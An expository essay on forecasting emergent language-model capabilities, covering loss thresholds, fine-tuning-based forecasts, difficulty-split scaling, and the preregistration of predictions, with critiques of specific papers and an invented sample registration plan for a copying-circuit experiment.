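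The threshold for original mathematics is also hard to locate as precisely as 0.76, because it depends on how often people tried. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a given open problem on each attempt. A thousand independent attempts would produce a solution about 10% of the time. For a better model with a one in 1,000 chance, they would produce one about 63% of the time. The first published solution would probably come from the better model, but the weaker one could also have found it. More attempts or an easier problem could have put the apparent threshold at a higher loss.

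Only the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is about future models. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" there but doesn't name a particular ability or test, so almost any impressive result from such a model could count as a success. OpenAI has tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. If the company has internal forecasts, with dates, of what its models would be able to do at 0.76, publishing them would provide much better evidence about that threshold than the losses alone.

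### How task data move a threshold

Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do at a given loss, and so does ordinary training on examples of a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to make forecasts. They wanted to know whether a larger model would do better than chance on a task that smaller models could only guess at. The method has three steps:

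1. Fine-tune several small models on different amounts of data from the task.
2. For each amount of data, find how strong a model has to be before it beats chance. More data moves this point toward weaker models.
3. Fit the trend and extend it back to the case with no fine-tuning, where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

In a hypothetical case, models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples beat chance once their pretraining loss is below 2.4. With 1,000 examples they need a loss below 2.3, and with 100 examples below 2.2. If the threshold keeps falling by 0.1 for every tenfold cut in data, a model with ten examples in its prompt should need a loss below 2.1. The experimenter can make this forecast without having a model with a loss that low.

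Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including the exam questions and math word problems that Du and colleagues used. In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would beat chance. They knew that the abilities would emerge because larger models had already passed these benchmarks, but they used only the smaller models in their fits. This is a better test than reading a threshold off a finished curve.

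A factor of four in computation gives little warning, though, because the threshold can differ by more than that between model families. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 models before they could do short arithmetic problems. The method also needs training examples of the task, which may not exist for an ability such as original research.

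Part of the difference between model families may come from how much of their training data resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this in more than 50 public models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Training on the test task means including material similar to the benchmark, such as other multiple-choice exam questions, rather than leaking the answers. At the same amount of computation, newer models scored higher than older ones on exam questions and math word problems. When the researchers first fine-tuned every model on the same task data, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

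The same treatment weakened the thresholds. As models trained on more task data, smaller ones began to score above chance, and the sharp change with size gradually disappeared. A threshold measured in untreated models therefore depends partly on how much similar material was in their training data. This probably also applies to the loss threshold of 2.2. Du and colleagues trained all their models on one mixture, with a fixed share of exam-like text, so the experiment couldn't show whether a larger share would have moved the threshold.

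Familiarity with the format probably doesn't fully explain the thresholds. One of the reading tests Du and colleagues used also has multiple-choice exam questions, with examples in the prompt, but scores on it rose from the beginning. They suspect the tasks with a threshold are simply harder.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked at difficulty within a single benchmark. They sorted the questions by difficulty and found that performance on easy and hard ones moved in opposite directions before the threshold. On hard questions, it first fell with model size and later rose. On easy questions, it rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The following invented scores show how this can produce a flat average:

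| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 36% | 14% | 25% |
| Third | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Fourth | 50% | 22% | 36% |
| Largest | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The separate scores were changing all along, and the average began to rise sharply when scores on the easy questions began to improve steadily. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the first three models had learned nothing and that an ability emerged at the fourth size.

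Wu and Lo turned this into a forecasting method. They fit trends for easy and hard questions separately, using models below the threshold, then combine the two trends to predict the average above it. Like the method of Snell and colleagues, theirs can predict where a threshold lies before any model has crossed it. But it needs a benchmark with enough questions at each level of difficulty, and it still assumes that larger models will train on a similar mixture.

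## Registering a prediction before the run

Researchers usually find thresholds in curves they have already seen, so their formulas have little chance to fail. Preregistration, a procedure that comes from clinical trials, gives the formulas that chance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how it works. Before starting the experiments, researchers file their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures.

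### What a written plan rules out

A claim about emergence depends on many small decisions, such as which score to use, what level counts as success, and which seeds and checkpoints to include. Researchers who make these decisions after seeing the curve can bias the result toward what they hoped for without meaning to. Different reasonable rules for defining emergence can place the same jump anywhere from step 3,100 to step 8,000. Two researchers who forecast step 4,000 and step 7,000 could then each find a rule that makes their own forecast exactly right.

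Trying many comparisons has a similar effect. If a change in the data does nothing, and a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that people do the same in deep learning when they search through a model's settings until the desired result appears. A dated plan also makes it harder to present a hypothesis suggested by the results as a prediction made before them.

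Papers often use the word "predict" for three quite different things:

| What the researcher did | What the researcher could still adjust |
|---|---|
| Fitted a formula to known results | The formula, its constants and the data to include |
| Tested the formula on existing models left out of the fit | Which models to leave out, and whether to try another formula after a failure |
| Predicted runs that nobody had made yet | Only what the plan left open |

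Dong tested forecasts on six further Pythia models that had already been trained. Dong reports fixing the ratio before measuring them, but the checkpoints had been public for years, and Aoyama and colleagues had already published work on when induction heads form in Pythia models.

### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early registered prediction about a large model. The company wanted to know how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

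average of −ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is the amount of computation, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the average is 2.0 for a model with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and 1.6 for a model with one thousandth. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the average by 0.8, so three more increases bring it to 1.6 × 0.8³ = 0.82 for GPT-4. The typical pass rate then rises from 20% for the second model to 44% for GPT-4.

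OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended and reports that it used only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was a real prediction about an expensive run, but it didn't test sudden emergence. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the analysis could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore leaves out problems that GPT-4 solves and small models never do, which would be better examples of emergent abilities.

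The same report gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a decision by what the person knew at the time instead of by how it turned out. Among smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI cites no public copy of the registered predictions, so outsiders can't check their wording or date. *Beyond Scaling* (2025), which tries to predict how much knowledge a model will retain from its training data, notes that the report doesn't explain the method in detail. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

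### Formulas for models not yet released

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published their formulas before the models that would test them came out. They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted S-shaped curves that predict performance on other tasks from these combinations. Wei and colleagues had called four of these tasks emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication.

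For the Persian questions, the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of the eight benchmark scores, minus 7.98. The weights add up to 10.26, so a model that scores 50% on all eight benchmarks should get about 5% on the Persian questions, and one that scores 80% should get about 56%.

The first version of the paper, in May 2024, included the formulas and a promise to report on new models four months later. By September, Ruan and colleagues had tested 20 new models, including the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. For math word problems that the models answered without written reasoning, the predictions were "a bit off", but still better than those based on training computation.

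This is good evidence that some apparent jumps between model sizes lie on a smooth curve, and that researchers can locate the rise using models that barely beat chance. It is less useful as a warning, because the formula requires the new model's own benchmark scores and so can't be applied until the model exists. The formula predicts one ability from several others. It doesn't predict when the ability will appear during training or how a different data mixture would change the timing.

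Ruan and colleagues report some results under the heading of preregistration that were not registered predictions. They tested their approach with existing models on three newer, harder benchmarks, fitting new formulas and choosing a separate cutoff between weaker and stronger models for each benchmark. In their original work on arithmetic, they had also lowered the cutoff because the usual one left too many nearly perfect models in the fit. That change made the test harder, so it gives little reason for suspicion, but it shows how many choices remain open until someone publishes a formula.

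### Objections and replies

One objection is that computational research depends on trial and error, so researchers can't specify everything in advance. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* notes that even psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits computational work and the development of methods. It suggests registering the procedure for choosing the settings, or running preliminary experiments first. Pilot runs were useful in both 2026 research programs on forecasting copying. Howe's pilot runs showed that the first artificial language let models copy from a fixed distance without forming the intended circuit. Dong left pilot seeds out of the final analysis.

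The distinction between exploring data and confirming a hypothesis is useful for judging Howe's timing ratio, although *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites work that calls the distinction misguided. Howe found the ratio by looking through 80 finished runs, then registered it and tested it on five new ones. The 80 runs show how well the pattern fits the data that suggested it, but only the new runs could have contradicted the registered prediction. Preregistration still allows researchers to explore data, and it lets readers see which results came from exploration and which from a test.

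A more serious problem is that a registration date proves little if the researcher could already have seen the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* compares NLP research to epidemiology, where people mostly analyze data instead of running trials. Anyone can download public checkpoints, look at the results, and register a "prediction" the next day. Small training runs need so little compute that a researcher could also do them in secret before registering. Howe used a single consumer graphics card for the whole program. A researcher could address this by letting a public lottery choose the seeds after the registration date, or by asking another group to do the test runs.

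Registration can also slow research down. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, favor registered reports, in which reviewers assess a plan before the results exist, and see them as a basis for slower and firmer science. Waiting for reviewers is a drawback when new models come out every few weeks. Filing a dated plan without review takes much less time, but nobody checks whether the test is demanding enough.

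### Howe's record

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* includes a list of its own failures. Howe had set stopping criteria, which were results that would count against a hypothesis or method, and four of them occurred:

| What Howe tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether any forecaster could keep false alarms to 5% in grokking on arithmetic | None could |
| Whether alarm levels fitted to one kind of grokking task would work on another | They failed in both directions |
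| Whether a spectral signal could give warning without knowledge of the task | It failed on fresh runs |
| Whether one training setting controls the delay between precursor and copying | Learning rate and batch size both changed it |

After the fourth failure, Howe could not use the registered rule to attribute the delay to a single setting. Howe then looked for another pattern, found the timing ratio, and labeled it exploratory until the new test.

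One registered metric turned out to reward late detection. Howe had planned to compare the precursor with the training loss by rank correlation alone. The two tied, so the precursor had no advantage under the registered rule, even though it gave far more notice. Howe reported this as a failure and then added lead time to the comparison. The change favors Howe's own method, so it calls for caution, but it is sensible for a test of forecasts. The paper also includes the original rule, so readers can judge the change.

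The experiment narrowly passed another test. Howe had required the slowest of the 30 runs to take at least 1.3 times as long to learn to copy as the fastest, so that there would be some variation to forecast. The actual ratio was 1.31. If the fastest run had learned to copy 50 steps later, the ratio would have been 1.298, below the requirement. Howe acknowledges this and describes the variation as modest.

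Howe kept the plans in a personal public repository and lists identifiers for the commits, which are saved versions of the files. Software calculates each identifier from the files' contents and the previous commit, so altering an old plan would change its identifier. Readers can therefore use the published list to check whether the plans have changed since the paper came out.

The commit history doesn't prove when Howe wrote the plans. The date in a commit comes from the author's own computer, and an author can rebuild the whole history before publishing it. Howe says that the commits were public from the start but acknowledges that no third party holds the registration. A copy that someone else archived before the runs would prove that the plans came first. Several of the reported failures count against Howe's own predictions, which makes it less likely that Howe wrote the plans to fit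 the results. This is a reason to trust Howe, but it doesn't prove the date.

### Dong's record

*The Kinetics of Training* also describes its main tests as preregistered, with protocols and pass or fail criteria fixed before the formal runs. However, the paper names no registry, repository or commit where a reader could find them. It refers to released data files and scripts, which would let others recompute the numbers but not check when the predictions were made, so readers have only Dong's word that the predictions came first. An outside record would have been easy to make, since Dong had already put an earlier paper on Zenodo, a public archive that dates each deposit.

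Dong reports one failed prediction, about how much longer the copying circuit takes to form when the copying data arrive late. Dong predicted before the run that this delay would level off as the model trained longer on plain text, but says that it grew without limit instead. However, two other passages in the paper describe the delay as leveling off, and one presents this as a consequence of the theory.

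The paper reports the same data as a failure in one place and a success in another. Both descriptions fit the measurements, because the delay was nearly the same after 600 and 1,200 steps of plain text, but after 3,600 steps the circuit didn't form at all. A useful registration would have stated which waiting times counted and how large an increase would refute the prediction.

Dong is clearer about a constant that seems to connect two circuits. In the theory, the ratio of a circuit's formation time to its precursor's is e^(β(K−1)), where K is the number of parts and β sets how much each extra part delays formation. For induction, K is 2 and the ratio is 1.241, which gives β = 0.22. For indirect object identification, Dong counts four parts and measures a ratio of 2.1, which gives β = 0.25. Dong treats these as one value of about 0.23 and labels the match a check made afterwards, not a prediction.

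That label is right. The match is weak evidence because a second circuit with five parts would give a β of 0.19, which is just as close to the value for induction. Elsewhere the paper gives the match more weight, citing it as support for one of the theory's assumptions.

Dong comes closest to forecasting new runs in a test of three previously untried combinations of settings. Formulas fitted to one setting at a time had errors of 1.3% and 8.4% on two combinations and 112% on the third, which was close to the threshold share. The abstract reports only the errors of 1% to 8%. Dong argues that the theory predicts a breakdown near the threshold, where parts compete for capacity. But the theory allows the parts to help or hinder one another, so it would have been consistent with an error in either direction.

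The abstract also leaves out that only 22 of the 32 cases in the head-removal experiment met the stricter registered criterion, though the body of the paper reports it.

### What registration cannot repair

A registered test can still be too easy. All six of Dong's forecasts for Pythia models fell within the registered limit of 25%, but a constant guess probably would have too. Besides the limit, the plan needed a better baseline and test models with different batch sizes or training data.

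Howe set a low bar for one of the tests on new settings. The forecast intervals were meant to contain 90% of emergence points, but the test required only 7 out of 10. Intervals that contained 70% of emergence points would pass about 65% of the time, and intervals that contained half would pass 17% of the time. In the actual test, the intervals contained all 10 points, so the low bar didn't affect the outcome.

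A plan also doesn't protect against a task that has an easier solution than the intended one. Dong fixed the design of the summing experiments in advance, and the networks still learned a shortcut. A registration should therefore include a test that can detect shortcuts and a rule for how to treat the main result if the networks fail it.

### A registration for one mixture experiment

The following invented plan tests whether Dong's rate account or the capacity account of Gu and colleagues explains the threshold share for copying.

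The test is to halve the speed at which copying passages change the attention heads. Under the rate account, this doubles the ratio c₀/(1 − c₀), where c₀ is the threshold share. If the threshold is normally 0.26, the ratio rises from 0.35 to 0.70, and the threshold rises to about 0.41. Under the capacity account, the threshold stays at 0.26.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Capability | Copying a random sequence of 64 different tokens when it appears a second time |
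| Model | The Pythia design with 70 million weights, trained from random starting weights |
| Score | The average probability of the right token during the second appearance, over 500 new sequences |
| Emergence rule | The first of three tests in a row with a score of at least 0.5, with a test every 100 steps |
| Shares | Copying passages make up 0.20, 0.35 or 0.55 of the tokens in every batch, and the rest is plain text from one named dataset |
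| Seeds | 12 per condition, the same 12 each time, chosen by a public lottery after the registration date |
| Budget | 20,000 steps, with crashed runs restarted and every run reported |
| Blocked runs | 12 models with one layer, which cannot form the circuit |
| Record | The plan and training code, filed with a public registry outside the laboratory |

The score is the probability a model gives the right token, because a loss-based rule would allow a shortcut. A model could learn that the next token is one of the 64 it has just seen, without learning which one. That would lower its loss from about 10.8 to 4.2 nats, but it would give the right token a probability of only about 0.02. The one-layer models serve as a check, since any that reach 0.5 must have passed some other way.

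To slow the updates, the training software keeps separate running averages of the gradients from copying passages and from plain text. It scales both the same way, then halves the copying part only for the weights that determine which positions each head attends to. Dong's formula implies a wait of about 850 steps at a share of 0.35 with normal updates. Even if the slower updates quadrupled that wait, the budget would be almost six times what the runs need.

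The plan then states how many of the 12 runs should learn to copy:

| Share of copying data | Speed of copying updates | Rate account | Capacity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | normal | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| 0.35 | normal | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| 0.35 | half | 2 or fewer | 10 or more |
| 0.55 | half | 10 or more | 10 or more |
| 0.55, one layer | normal | 0 | 0 |

The two accounts predict different results only in the third row. The other rows are controls. The first two check that the threshold lies between 0.20 and 0.35 in this setup, and the fourth checks that half-speed updates don't prevent learning. If any of these controls fails, the experiment tests neither account. A pilot with other seeds should confirm the normal threshold before anyone files the plan, and the experimenter should recalculate the shares if the threshold is outside that range.

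A second stage tests whether slower updates only delay the circuit's formation, which would not destroy circuits that already exist. The experimenter takes the runs that learned to copy at 0.35 with normal updates, halves the copying updates, and trains for another 20,000 steps. The rate account predicts that the score will end below 0.5 in at least ten of these runs, because plain text now degrades the circuit faster than copying passages restore it. The capacity account predicts that this will happen in at most two.

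These results would refute each account:

- The rate account fails if ten or more runs learn to copy at 0.35 with half-speed updates.
- The capacity account fails, as an explanation of this threshold, if two or fewer do and at least ten of the existing circuits dissolve in the second stage.

Any other combination is inconclusive. If a condition's true success rate is 5%, three or more of its 12 runs will succeed only about 2% of the time, so chance is unlikely to overturn a clear prediction. If the true rate is 50%, the number of successes will fall in one of the two decisive ranges about 4% of the time.

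A failure of the rate account would not confirm the capacity account, because anyone who expects slower updates to cause only a delay would also predict ten or more successes in the third row. An ideal learner should form the circuit at a share far below the 0.26 threshold. Defenders of the capacity account would also have to explain this gap before they could take credit for predicting that the threshold stays at 0.26.
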